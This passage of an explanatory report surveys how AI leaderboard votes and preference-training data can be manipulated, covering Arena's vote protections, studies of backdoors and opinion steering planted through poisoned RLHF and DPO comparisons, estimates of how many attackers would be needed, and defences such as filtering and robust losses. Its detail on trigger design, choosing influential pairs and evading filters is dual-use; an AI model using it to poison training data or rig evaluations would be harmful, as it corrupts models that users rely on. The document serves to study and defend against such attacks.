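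Balancing prompt groups is still a proposal, and no one has tested how much manipulation it would prevent. Fleisig and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, also untested, that blends the scores of similar prompts and answers so that each additional comparison of the same kind has less effect. They warn that the calculation could require a lot of computing power.

A simpler measure against added models would be to refuse submissions of many similar models at once. But this would conflict with Arena's practice of letting developers test several versions of a model before release.

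### What Arena does in 2026

Several of Arena's developers are co-authors of the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. Before that work began, the site had bot protection from the internet company Cloudflare, rate limits and some detection of malicious users. Its later announcements record these changes:

| Date | Protection |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google's reCAPTCHA on every chat and vote, and a daily limit on votes per network address, both listed in the policy |
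| July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that ask models to identify themselves |
| September 2025 | Removal of votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| January 2026 | More consistent use of the vote filters |
| March 2026 | Only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos |

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) also mentions a delay before each leaderboard update, which lets staff deal with problems by hand. LMArena was then still planning optional login and further statistical checks. It added the checks in September, but Arena's *Product Changelog*, which covers May to October 2026, mentions no login requirement for voting.

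It is unclear which of the May 2025 measures still apply. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, no longer lists any security measures for votes, and neither does the current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena may have stopped describing its defences to avoid helping attackers. According to Arena's FAQ, visitors can submit as many votes as they like, so the daily limit either has been removed or is too high for ordinary visitors to notice.

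The filter for repeated prompts comes closest to a rule requiring new ones, but it is much weaker. Arena counts how often each prompt appears and keeps only a limited number of votes on the most frequent 0.5%. This removes about 10% of all votes. Less than 4% of votes involve attempts to identify the models. These figures don't measure how much rigging the filters prevent, and many of the repeated prompts are probably greetings or popular riddles from honest visitors.

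Arena says that the September 2025 filter removes arbitrary votes, which suggests that apathetic voters were its main target. Arena hasn't published the test, the threshold or the number of votes removed. When it applied its vote filters more consistently in January 2026, rankings hardly changed. Either few bad votes were left, or the filters missed them.

Before the change to video voting, members of Arena's Discord community could vote on videos that other people had requested, which gave organised groups an obvious way to manipulate the results. The change removed that opportunity, but it also removed a way to check whether voters agreed, because those videos were a rare case in which several people judged the same pair.

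*The Leaderboard Illusion* led Arena to change how it treats models rather than voters. Arena has kept the promises about multiple versions, retired models and provisional scores that it made in its reply to the paper. It has also extended the provisional label to any model tested anonymously before release, however many versions the developer tried.

Other changes since May 2025 have made the site easier to manipulate or harder to check. The earlier policy normally required 3,000 votes before a model joined the leaderboard, while the current one requires at least 1,000. To gain 10 points, an average model would need about 86 false wins if it had 3,000 votes, but only 29 if it had 1,000. Under the earlier policy, Arena also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but it now says that it releases a fraction of its data. This gives attackers less data to use, but it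 also makes it harder for outsiders to look for rigging.

Arena still sets no fixed limit on how many versions a developer may test, although Hays and colleagues found evidence that extra copies improve a developer's chances. Its current policy restricts the leaderboard to "first-party" models, meaning those offered by their original developers. This should make it harder to add copies of someone else's model, as Fleisig and colleagues simulated. By late October 2026, Arena had announced neither harmonic weighting nor balanced prompt groups.

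### The protections compared

| Protection | Attack tested | Result | Live or simulated | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login with 50 interactions per account | Votes for one model | Adds $2,060 at $0.50 per account | Calculation only | Less privacy and some lost visitors |
| CAPTCHAs | Votes for one model | Adds $412 at $0.002 each | In Arena's 2025 policy, effect on rigging unpublished | Small delays |
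| A new prompt every time | Votes for one model | Adds up to $453,200, but probably far less | Calculation only, with a weaker filter in live use | Lost votes on common questions |
| Test for unusual voters | Random votes and votes between other models | Works at first, but detection falls to 20% after the strongest attack adapts | Simulated, with an unpublished version in live use | Some wrongly flagged voters |
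| Noisy published scores | Votes that follow the public ranking | Detection improves as noise increases | Simulated | A less accurate ranking |
| Suspending repetitive voters | Voting for one model and skipping the rest | Removes 80% of the gain | Simulated | Few people affected |
| Discarding improbable votes | Votes between other models | Leaves gains of 6 to 7 places at the strictest setting | Simulated | Lost minority opinions |
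| Harmonic weighting, β = 0.75 | Added models | Largest gain falls from 15 places to 8, average rises from 2.74 to 2.81 | Simulated | Less weight for wins by low-ranked models |
| Balancing prompt groups | None | Unknown | Proposal only | Too much weight for small groups if all count equally |

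## What poisoned comparisons do to trained models

Someone who wants to change a chatbot's behavior rather than its leaderboard rank has to get false comparisons into its training data. Researchers have measured what share of the data must be false by altering copies of existing datasets and training models on them. Their results range from 0.5% to more than 5%, mostly because they tested different attacks on different kinds of training.

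### How a false comparison reaches a chatbot

Suppose someone asks how to treat a burn, and a contributor marks an answer that recommends butter as better than one that recommends cool water. In RLHF, this label first makes the reward model slightly more likely to score butter above water. The chatbot is then trained on its own answers, so the label can change its advice only if it sometimes suggests butter during this training and gets a high score for it.

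DPO trains the chatbot directly on the false label, which makes the butter answer more probable relative to the water answer, even if the chatbot would never have suggested butter itself. But a model that learns to prefer one given answer to another may not write such answers itself. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers critical of AI. The models learned to prefer the planted answers, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote in reply to new prompts.

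An attacker who flips labels can use only the answers already in the dataset, while one who injects data can write new ones. Arena visitors are mostly limited to false labels, but OpenAssistant's volunteers could also write replies. Anyone who republishes an altered copy of a public dataset could use either method.

General damage takes far more false labels than a backdoor, because honest labels contradict the false ones. Suppose honest raters always choose the water answer, and an attacker flips a share r of the labels on pairs like this. The reward model's loss is lowest when the good answer's score exceeds the bad one's by

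gap = ln((1 − r) / r)

The gap shrinks from 2.9 when 5% of the labels are false to 1.1 when 25% are, and disappears only at 50%. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) flipped labels without adding a trigger. They found that flipping 25% of the pairs, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

A backdoor avoids contradiction from honest labels when no honest prompt contains its trigger. All the labels on prompts with the trigger can then be false, however small their share of the dataset. Attempts to steer a model on one subject benefit in a similar way, because few honest pairs mention the subject.

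### Backdoors in RLHF

The standard experiment on backdoors in RLHF, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), used Llama 2 models and the part of Anthropic's HH dataset in which crowdworkers chose the less harmful of two answers. It simulated a rater who adds a secret trigger to prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The table shows how often the smaller reward model, with 7 billion parameters, scored the safer answer higher.

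| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253 pairs) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A trigger that only erased the model's preference for safe answers would lower accuracy to 50%, and one that completely reversed it would lower accuracy to about 26% (100% minus 74%). By this measure, poisoning 212 pairs produced about two-thirds of a full reversal, and poisoning 5% of the dataset produced nearly all of it. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

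The chatbots were much harder to corrupt than the reward models. When Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only once 5% of the pairs were false. If they ran the final training stage twice, or if all the false pairs concerned one harmful topic, 3% was enough, though in the second case the backdoor worked mainly on that topic.

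Much of this difference probably arises because a chatbot that already tends to refuse harmful requests seldom writes a harmful answer, so the corrupted reward model seldom has one to reward. Poisoning more prompts creates more opportunities to reward harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because it already has to handle disagreement among honest raters.

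The 5% figure depends on conditions that favour the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, and the same poisoned prompts appeared in both the reward model's training and the chatbot's practice. The earlier fine-tuning stage, in which the chatbot learns to imitate good answers, also included the poisoned examples, although the researchers say the attack works without this.

### Steering opinion on one subject

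An advertiser or campaigner would want a chatbot to praise or criticise something to every user, without a trigger. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Best-of-Venom* with six subjects, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They used another language model to write answers that mentioned the subject favourably or unfavourably, and added pairs in which these answers usually won.

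The experiment used two datasets with poisoned pairs added: 2,000 (4.6%) in the helpfulness part of HH and 3,500 (1%) in Stanford Human Preferences. The second dataset consists of unpaid judgments, since its 349,000 training pairs come from Reddit users' upvotes and downvotes. The poisoned pairs were added to the finished dataset, so the experiment does not test whether anyone could achieve the same result by voting on Reddit.

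The chatbot, an 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the one that the poisoned reward model scored highest. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of subject, sentiment and dataset. Success meant that the chatbot expressed the chosen view in at least 10% of its answers and that this share had been rising. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the chatbot praised the subject in at least 95% of its answers, whether or not the prompt was related to the subject. In five of the twelve attempts at criticism, it criticized the subject in 3% of its answers or less.

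People would soon notice a chatbot that praises a soft drink in nearly every answer. The poisoned reward models would be harder to spot, because they were as accurate as clean ones on ordinary pairs.

These results also suggest that the attack works better when the chatbot already expresses the chosen view. It worked every time the chatbot did so in more than 5.3% of its answers before the rounds began. Baumgärtner and colleagues had raised that share by adding poisoned answers to the fine-tuning data, where they made up 2.3% or 5.1% of the examples. The attack therefore needed more poisoned data than the 1% of false comparisons in its headline figure.

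### Backdoors in DPO

When Pathmanathan and colleagues attacked DPO by flipping random pairs and adding a trigger, they still needed 4% to 5% of the same Anthropic data, although DPO should be easier to poison because it does not depend on what the chatbot writes in practice. They reached a similar effect with 0.5%, about 212 pairs, by first training a model on the clean data and then picking the pairs on which that model most strongly favoured the correct answer.

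The table shows GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful a poisoned Llama 2 model's answers were. A pass is one run through the training data.

| Share poisoned | Random pairs, 2 passes | Chosen pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Chosen pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
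| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The 0.5% result depends heavily on repeated training. After five passes through the data, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%, but after two passes it did hardly more harm than poisoning a random 0.5%.

Picking the most influential pairs also requires knowledge that most contributors lack, because those pairs differed between models. The top 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and Llama 2's overlapped with neither. A volunteer who doesn't know which model a developer will train, or what everyone else will contribute, can't pick these pairs in advance. Someone who alters a finished dataset before passing it on would have a better chance.

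Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, provide mathematics that helps to explain why some flips matter more than others. They study a simplified form of DPO in which the model's preferences depend on a fixed list of numerical features of each answer. Let v be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, multiplied by β, and let m be the margin by which the model currently favours the chosen one. The gradient of the loss on that pair is

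before the flip: −σ(−m) × v

after the flip: σ(m) × v

Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly v, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore look for the smallest set of pairs whose vectors add up to the change they want.

In this simplified model, m is also the product of v and everything the model has learned since training began. The vectors of pairs with a large margin therefore point most strongly in the direction that honest data moves the model, and flipping those pairs pushes it the opposite way. This fits the success of the pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues chose.

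Yang and colleagues tested their methods on only 50 and 401 pairs from the Reddit dataset. They set each target by flipping 7 or 10 labels themselves, then checked whether their methods could find those labels. The tests show that the search can work, but they do not give a threshold for a real chatbot.

### Differences between models and subjects

Models vary widely in how easily DPO plants a backdoor in them. In *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), researchers altered 3% of the HH pairs so that, when a trigger was present, the winning answer mentioned one of two companies or one of two political subjects. They trained 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how much more often each model mentioned the subject when the trigger appeared. The average increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

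Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Results for a single model could also vary widely by subject. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Donald Trump 47 points more often but immigration less than 1 point more often. The trigger mattered too. Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points when the trigger was an ordinary sentence and by 97 when it was a word that looked out of place.

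Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B, they fitted the formula

ln f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share of the data. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large effect, but this formula suggests the opposite. It predicts mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 19% at 4%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the effect by about four, so the first point does little.

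A second test used flipped pairs so that a trigger would make answers worse in one respect. With 5% of the data poisoned, helpfulness dropped sharply in nearly every model, but honesty barely changed in most. Some backdoors also responded to triggers that were not in the data. When the trigger was a date in either of two years, the models behaved just as badly when given dates from later years.

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, deliberately sought this kind of generalisation. They wanted a chatbot to give harmful answers to violent requests made in an angry tone, whatever the wording. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests with angry phrases that had not appeared in training, compared with 24% of normal inputs.

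Part of the 48-point difference probably comes from the requests themselves, because angry, violent requests may draw more harmful answers anyway. A model with a backdoor triggered by an unrelated word still gave harmful answers to 48% of the same angry requests. Compared with that model, training on angry phrases added 24 points. The result is still serious, because ordinary users could set off a backdoor tied to angry phrases without knowing it exists.

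### Poison at more than one stage

Chatbots usually go through fine-tuning before preference training, and the data for the two stages may come from different places. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned one or both stages, using Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They measured how often the finished chatbot complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. These are their results for the smallest Qwen3 model with DPO:

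| Share of refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Share of preference pairs poisoned | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

A backdoor planted during fine-tuning was only dormant after clean preference training, though it seemed to have been removed. A smaller amount of poison in the preference data then brought it back. The researchers describe poisoning 0.5% at fine-tuning and 1% at preference training as the same budget as 1.5% at one stage, but the datasets differ in size. The 0.5% is a share of 4,500 examples in which the chatbot should refuse, or about 23 examples. If the preference set was the full 42,537 pairs, the combined attack used about 450 false examples and the single-stage attack about 640.

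With RLHF, the two stages depended on each other even more. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own. Combined with poison in 2% of the refusal examples, it produced a working backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. The practice explanation predicts this, because fine-tuning on harmful answers leads the chatbot to produce answers that the corrupted reward model can reward.

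Differences in training may explain why the finding that 5% was not enough on its own seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's results. Rando and Tramèr's chatbots were first fine-tuned on data that included poisoned examples, while Sanderson and colleagues had trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals, which would make harmful answers rarer.

The two stages can have different attackers. When each attacker used a different trigger and both triggers appeared together, the later stage had the stronger effect. Preference data from volunteers would usually enter at that stage.

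### False knowledge from users' votes

All of these experiments assume that an attacker can change the data directly, but chatbot users can only write prompts and react to the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a user's up and down votes are enough to teach a model something false. The simulated attacker prompts the model so that it produces a true or a false statement with roughly equal probability, then upvotes the false one and downvotes the true one, with votes that look like any other feedback.

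The researchers mixed 200 such votes with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train Zephyr 7B, a small open model, with KTO, which is similar to DPO but uses single ratings instead of pairs. They tested it on a made-up animal, fake financial news and insecure programming habits.

| What the attacker taught | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal exists | False answer chosen 51–65% of the time, up from 5% | Almost no effect |
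| Fake financial news | False answer chosen 81% of the time, up from 34% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code | Insecure version chosen 53% of the time | 60% of solutions insecure |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. On open-ended questions about the false facts, its answers still matched its earlier knowledge with up to 2,000 bad votes among 5,000. With 5,000 among 10,000, it repeated the falsehood 16% of the time. The votes changed what the model recognised as true but seldom made it state the falsehood in its own answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing habit, such as writing insecure code, is easier than replacing a fact.

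When the animal test was repeated with DPO, the model chose the false answer about 11 percentage points more often on multiple-choice questions and gave false open-ended answers 5 points more often. The paper calls these effects comparable with those of KTO, but the multiple-choice increase was less than a quarter as large. The code result therefore matters most in practice, because 200 votes affected the code the model wrote.

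The researchers simulated the votes, and the attacker supplied 10% of them. When they cut this to 100 bad votes among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake financial news 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of bad votes matters more than their share, because ordinary feedback on other subjects doesn't contradict the false claim.

### Why the thresholds differ

| Study | Training | False data | Share | Result |
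|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Reward model only | Random flips with a trigger | 0.5% | Preference for safe answers reversed |
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Full RLHF | Random flips with a trigger | 5% | Backdoor in the chatbot |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024 | Best of 32 answers | Added pairs, no trigger | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024 | DPO | Random flips with a trigger | 4–5% | Clearly more harmful answers |
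| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024 | DPO | Chosen flips with a trigger | 0.5% | Similar after five passes |
| Fu and colleagues, 2024 | DPO | Rewritten answers with a trigger | 3% | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 points |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2025 | DPO | Flips with varied angry phrases | 1% | 72% harmful answers |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | DPO | Random flips with a trigger | 1.5–2% | 93–100% harmful answers |
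| Sanderson and colleagues, 2026 | Full RLHF | Random flips with a trigger | 5% | Almost no effect alone |

Some of the lowest figures describe only part of an attack. Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% is for the reward model, which users never see, and the 0.5% for DPO applies only if the attacker chooses the pairs. For random flips, the range is 1.5% to 5% with DPO, and at least 5% with RLHF in the two studies that looked for a threshold.

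The share of poisoned data an attack appears to need also depends on how its success is scored. Rando and Tramèr looked for a visible drop in the safety scores of 224 answers, while later studies counted harmful answers. When Dutta and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B using RLHF with a fixed trigger word in only 1% of the pairs, the model gave harmful answers to 62% of violent requests containing the word, compared with 24% of normal inputs. They poisoned only violent requests and also included poisoned data in fine-tuning, and both choices would lower the share needed.

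Newer models are still vulnerable to poisoning. Poisoning a model by flipping randomly chosen comparisons required 4% to 5% of the data with Llama 2 and DPO in 2024, but no more than 2% with Qwen3 in 2026. The fine-tuning, triggers and scoring also changed, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are easier to poison, but there is no clear sign that they are more resistant. None of the chatbots tested had more than 32 billion parameters, so the experiments provide little evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

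Theoretical results are less alarming. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many pairs an attacker must add to an existing dataset to make a model behave almost exactly as the attacker wants. According to Yang and colleagues, this number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, so an attacker would need ten times as many false pairs to corrupt a dataset ten times as large.

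This result differs from the finding that 100 bad votes work even among 10,000 others because the attackers have very different goals. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour across all prompts, so honest pairs counteract the poisoned ones. Few honest pairs counteract a false claim about one subject. More honest data should therefore protect a model well against general damage, but much less against a backdoor or a narrow falsehood. The evidence for this weaker protection is thin, since it comes from multiple-choice questions put to one small model.

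The theory also suggests that DPO resists large changes better than RLHF, but most experiments find DPO easier to poison. One likely reason is that the theory assumes RLHF always finds the best chatbot for a given reward model. In practice, the chatbot has trouble discovering harmful answers by trial and error, which seems to be RLHF's main protection.

### How many people an attack would take

In Arena's public release of 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, a share of 0.5% is 700 votes, and 5% is 7,000. In earlier Arena data, the average visitor contributed about 2.7 conversations and the busiest 1% of voters about 65 votes each. At those rates, the attack would take this many people or accounts:

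| Votes the attacker must supply | At 2.7 votes each | At 65 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the release: 700 | 260 | 11 |
| 5% of the release: 7,000 | 2,600 | 108 |
| 0.5% of all votes in the period: 40,000 | 15,000 | 620 |
| 5% of all votes in the period: 400,000 | 150,000 | 6,200 |

The first two rows assume that every false vote ends up in the release. The last two assume that LMArena drew the release at random from about eight million votes, an estimate based on its later figure of two million a month. An attacker couldn't know which of those votes LMArena would publish, so they would have to supply the same share of all the votes cast. Publishing only a sample therefore makes the attack far more work, though it doesn't lower the poisoned share.

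Poisoning is easier if it depends on the number of false votes rather than their share. Casting the 200 votes in *LLM Hypnosis* would then take 74 average visitors, or three or four busy ones, regardless of the dataset's size.

In OpenAssistant, an attacker would usually have needed to supply two of the three rankings of each set of replies. A paid project can be more vulnerable to a single person. In the Anthropic data that most of these experiments used, 5% is 2,127 comparisons. The average crowdworker on the wider HH project supplied about 2,400 conversations, so one dishonest worker could have reached the 5% threshold alone if nobody checked the work and all of it went into the part of the dataset that these experiments used.

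None of the studies described here documents a confirmed case of someone poisoning a released volunteer preference dataset to change a model. In the experiments, the researchers altered the data themselves. The volunteers who pasted ChatGPT's text into OpenAssistant were probably saving time rather than trying to change what models learn. The lack of a documented case is only weakly reassuring, because the poisoned models in these experiments usually behaved normally until the trigger appeared.

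## Which protections have worked in training

Someone who downloads a preference dataset can't limit how often its contributors vote or make them log in, but can remove suspicious pairs, train in a way that tolerates false labels, use the data for only part of the training, or inspect the finished model. Some of these measures work well against random errors, and others limit very large attacks. But no defence in the experiments described here removed a backdoor that had entered a chatbot through its preference data.

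### Removing pairs that look wrong

One way to filter a dataset is to score both answers in each pair with a reward model trained on trusted data, then delete the pairs whose labels disagree with the scores.

Honest disagreement limits how well a reward model can filter out false labels. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a reward model trained on unaltered Anthropic data matched 73% of people's choices. If an attacker flipped 5% of the labels at random, such a model's predictions would differ from about 73% of the flipped labels and 27% of the honest ones. Deleting all those pairs would cut the share of false labels from 5% to 1.9%, but seven of every eight deleted pairs would have honest labels.

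With plenty of data, that loss may be acceptable. The filter should also work better against attackers who flip the clearest pairs, because those labels differ most from the trusted model's predictions. However, it would also delete sincere choices by people whose tastes differ from those predictions.

The filter is weaker against attackers who write their own answers. When Baumgärtner and colleagues planted pairs that praised or criticised a subject, the planted answers closely resembled the originals. They measured how often a reward model trained on clean data agreed with the planted labels. The table uses those rates to estimate how the filter would have affected their two datasets.

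| | Anthropic data (HH) | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pairs kept | 72% | 73% |
| Planted pairs kept | 52% | 61% |
| Planted pairs per 100 honest ones, before filtering | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Planted pairs per 100 honest ones, after filtering | 3.3 | 0.8 |

Someone using this filter would lose more than a quarter of the honest data and still have most of the problem. Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't run it, but they also concluded that poisoned preferences are too hard to detect for filtering to be a good defence.

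An ensemble of reward models wouldn't help much if each model trained on a random part of the same dataset, because every part would contain about the same share of false pairs. Dividing the data by contributor would be better, since all of one attacker's pairs would then fall into a single part.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead used the reward model's internal activity to filter pairs. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They kept 32 of its 16,384 features that differed strongly between chosen and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated highly relevant to safety. A pair scores highly if its chosen answer activates the "safe" features more, and the "unsafe"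 ones less, than its rejected answer does. The filter deletes the lowest-scoring pairs.

The table shows how often new reward models preferred the safer answer after different filters had removed 4% of the data.

| Pairs removed | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Random pairs | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Pairs with the lowest reward-model margin | 92.8% | 94.5% |
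| Pairs with the lowest SAFER score | 94.2% | 96.5% |

SAFER beat both alternatives at every removal rate from 2% to 10%, so its advantage is probably real, but it is small. With random removal alone, the smaller model's score ranged from 91.2% to 93.0% depending on the rate. Removing more than 4% gave smaller gains, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the loss of rare but informative pairs. Filtering by the reward model's own margin did little better than deleting pairs at random.

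This experiment tested the filter on ordinary noise, since nobody had planted false labels in the data. Shi and colleagues separately used the same scores to choose labels to flip, and flipping the top 5% cut the smaller model's safety score to 71.8%. Reversing a label also reverses its SAFER score, so these flipped pairs should move to the bottom of the ranking, where the filter removes pairs first. But the researchers didn't test the filter on this attack, and in practice the filter's features would come from a reward model trained on the suspect data.

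### Correcting the loss for random errors

A developer can also keep every pair and change the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped. If L is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, their version is

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

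Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and the model favours the better answer by a margin of 3.

| Label | Share of labels | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 0.05 | −2.20 |
| Flipped | 30% | 3.05 | 5.30 |
| Average | – | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The corrected average equals what the ordinary loss would have been with no flipped labels, but it is less precise. In the paper's theory, the upper limit on the model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, a developer would therefore need 25 times as much data for the same guarantee as with none flipped.

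In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels at random. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, while the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. Applying the correction to a reward model raised the score after RLHF from 0.78 to 0.94. The true error rate in Anthropic's data is unknown, so they tried four assumed rates (ε) and got the best result with 10%. Llama 2's win rate then improved by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

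No attacker took part in these tests, and the correction depends on errors being random. If an attacker flips every label on one subject and none elsewhere, no honest labels on that subject remain to counter them, and the correction strengthens what the model learns from the flipped labels. Ordinary DPO gives a label less weight in training as the model comes to agree with it. With ε set to 30%, the corrected loss starts at 2.5 times ordinary DPO's starting weight, and is still at 1.5 times that starting weight when the model is fully confident.

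### Trimming the most influential pairs

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed two methods for attackers who choose which labels to flip. Both start by giving each pair an impact score:

impact = β × (distance between the features of the two answers)

In the simplified form of DPO described earlier, this score is exactly how far flipping a pair's label would move the gradient. The score doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label.

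The user then estimates K, the largest number of labels an attacker could have flipped. Trim-K deletes the K pairs with the highest impact and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives the top K less weight:

weight = exp(−(K + 1 − rank) / τ)

In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The pair with the highest impact therefore had a weight of 0.09, a pair halfway down the top K had 0.30, and the last pair had almost 1. Both methods limit the damage a false label could do without identifying which labels are false, so honest labels on the same pairs lose influence too.

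For Trim-K, the guarantee is that an attack changes the gradient, compared with ordinary training on clean data, by no more than

B + Kδ / (N − K)

N is the number of pairs, δ is the highest impact among the pairs that remain, and B is the error caused by deleting honest data. The second term describes the attacker's best remaining option, flipping K of the remaining pairs. The guarantee covers every choice of up to K flips, including those of an attacker who knows about the defence. But it applies only to models with fixed features and one adjustable weight per feature, which excludes ordinary chatbots. Its bound on the final model's drift is also loose if the loss is nearly flat.

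An earlier paper by Yang and colleagues gives another kind of assurance for the same simplified models, a minimum number of flips needed to reach an attacker's exact target model. One flip can move the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target model. If ‖g‖ is 200 and β is 0.1, the attack needs at least 1,000 flips. Someone who has only the downloaded data can't calculate this minimum reliably, because it requires clean labels and a guess at the attacker's aim.

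The main test of trimming used 160,000 pairs from the Reddit-based Stanford dataset. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels either at random, on the pairs with the highest impact, or in a combination chosen to push the model towards a target. They then measured the distance (KL divergence, where zero means no difference) between each trained model and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, averaged over prompts with 100 possible answers each. Some versions also used regularisation, a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

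| Training method | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with regularisation | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight for labels the model finds surprising (DR-DPO) | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
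| Trim-K with regularisation | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with regularisation | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Penalty designed for shifts in the data (WDPO) | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

No method did best in every test. The flip-rate correction was the best by far against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. DR-DPO, in effect a gentle version of filtering by disagreement, did worse than ordinary DPO in all three tests. As a model learns false labels, it can start to disagree with the honest ones.

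Trim-K got its best result, 0.018, in a favourable test, where attacker and defender ranked the pairs in the same way and the defence deleted every flipped pair. Against targeted flips, it caught only 42% and did worse than ordinary DPO. In that test, regularisation accounted for most of the improvement, and WDPO, an older method built for a different problem, did slightly better. The experiments included no attack designed to avoid the trimmed pairs, so they don't test the part of the guarantee that covers an informed attacker.

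The defence also has a drawback when the attack is small. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used 6,000 training pairs from each of three datasets and measured the distance over two answers per prompt, so its figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | 5% flipped, ordinary DPO | 5% flipped, Trim-K with regularisation | 30% flipped, ordinary DPO | 30% flipped, Trim-K with regularisation |
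|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic (HH) | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

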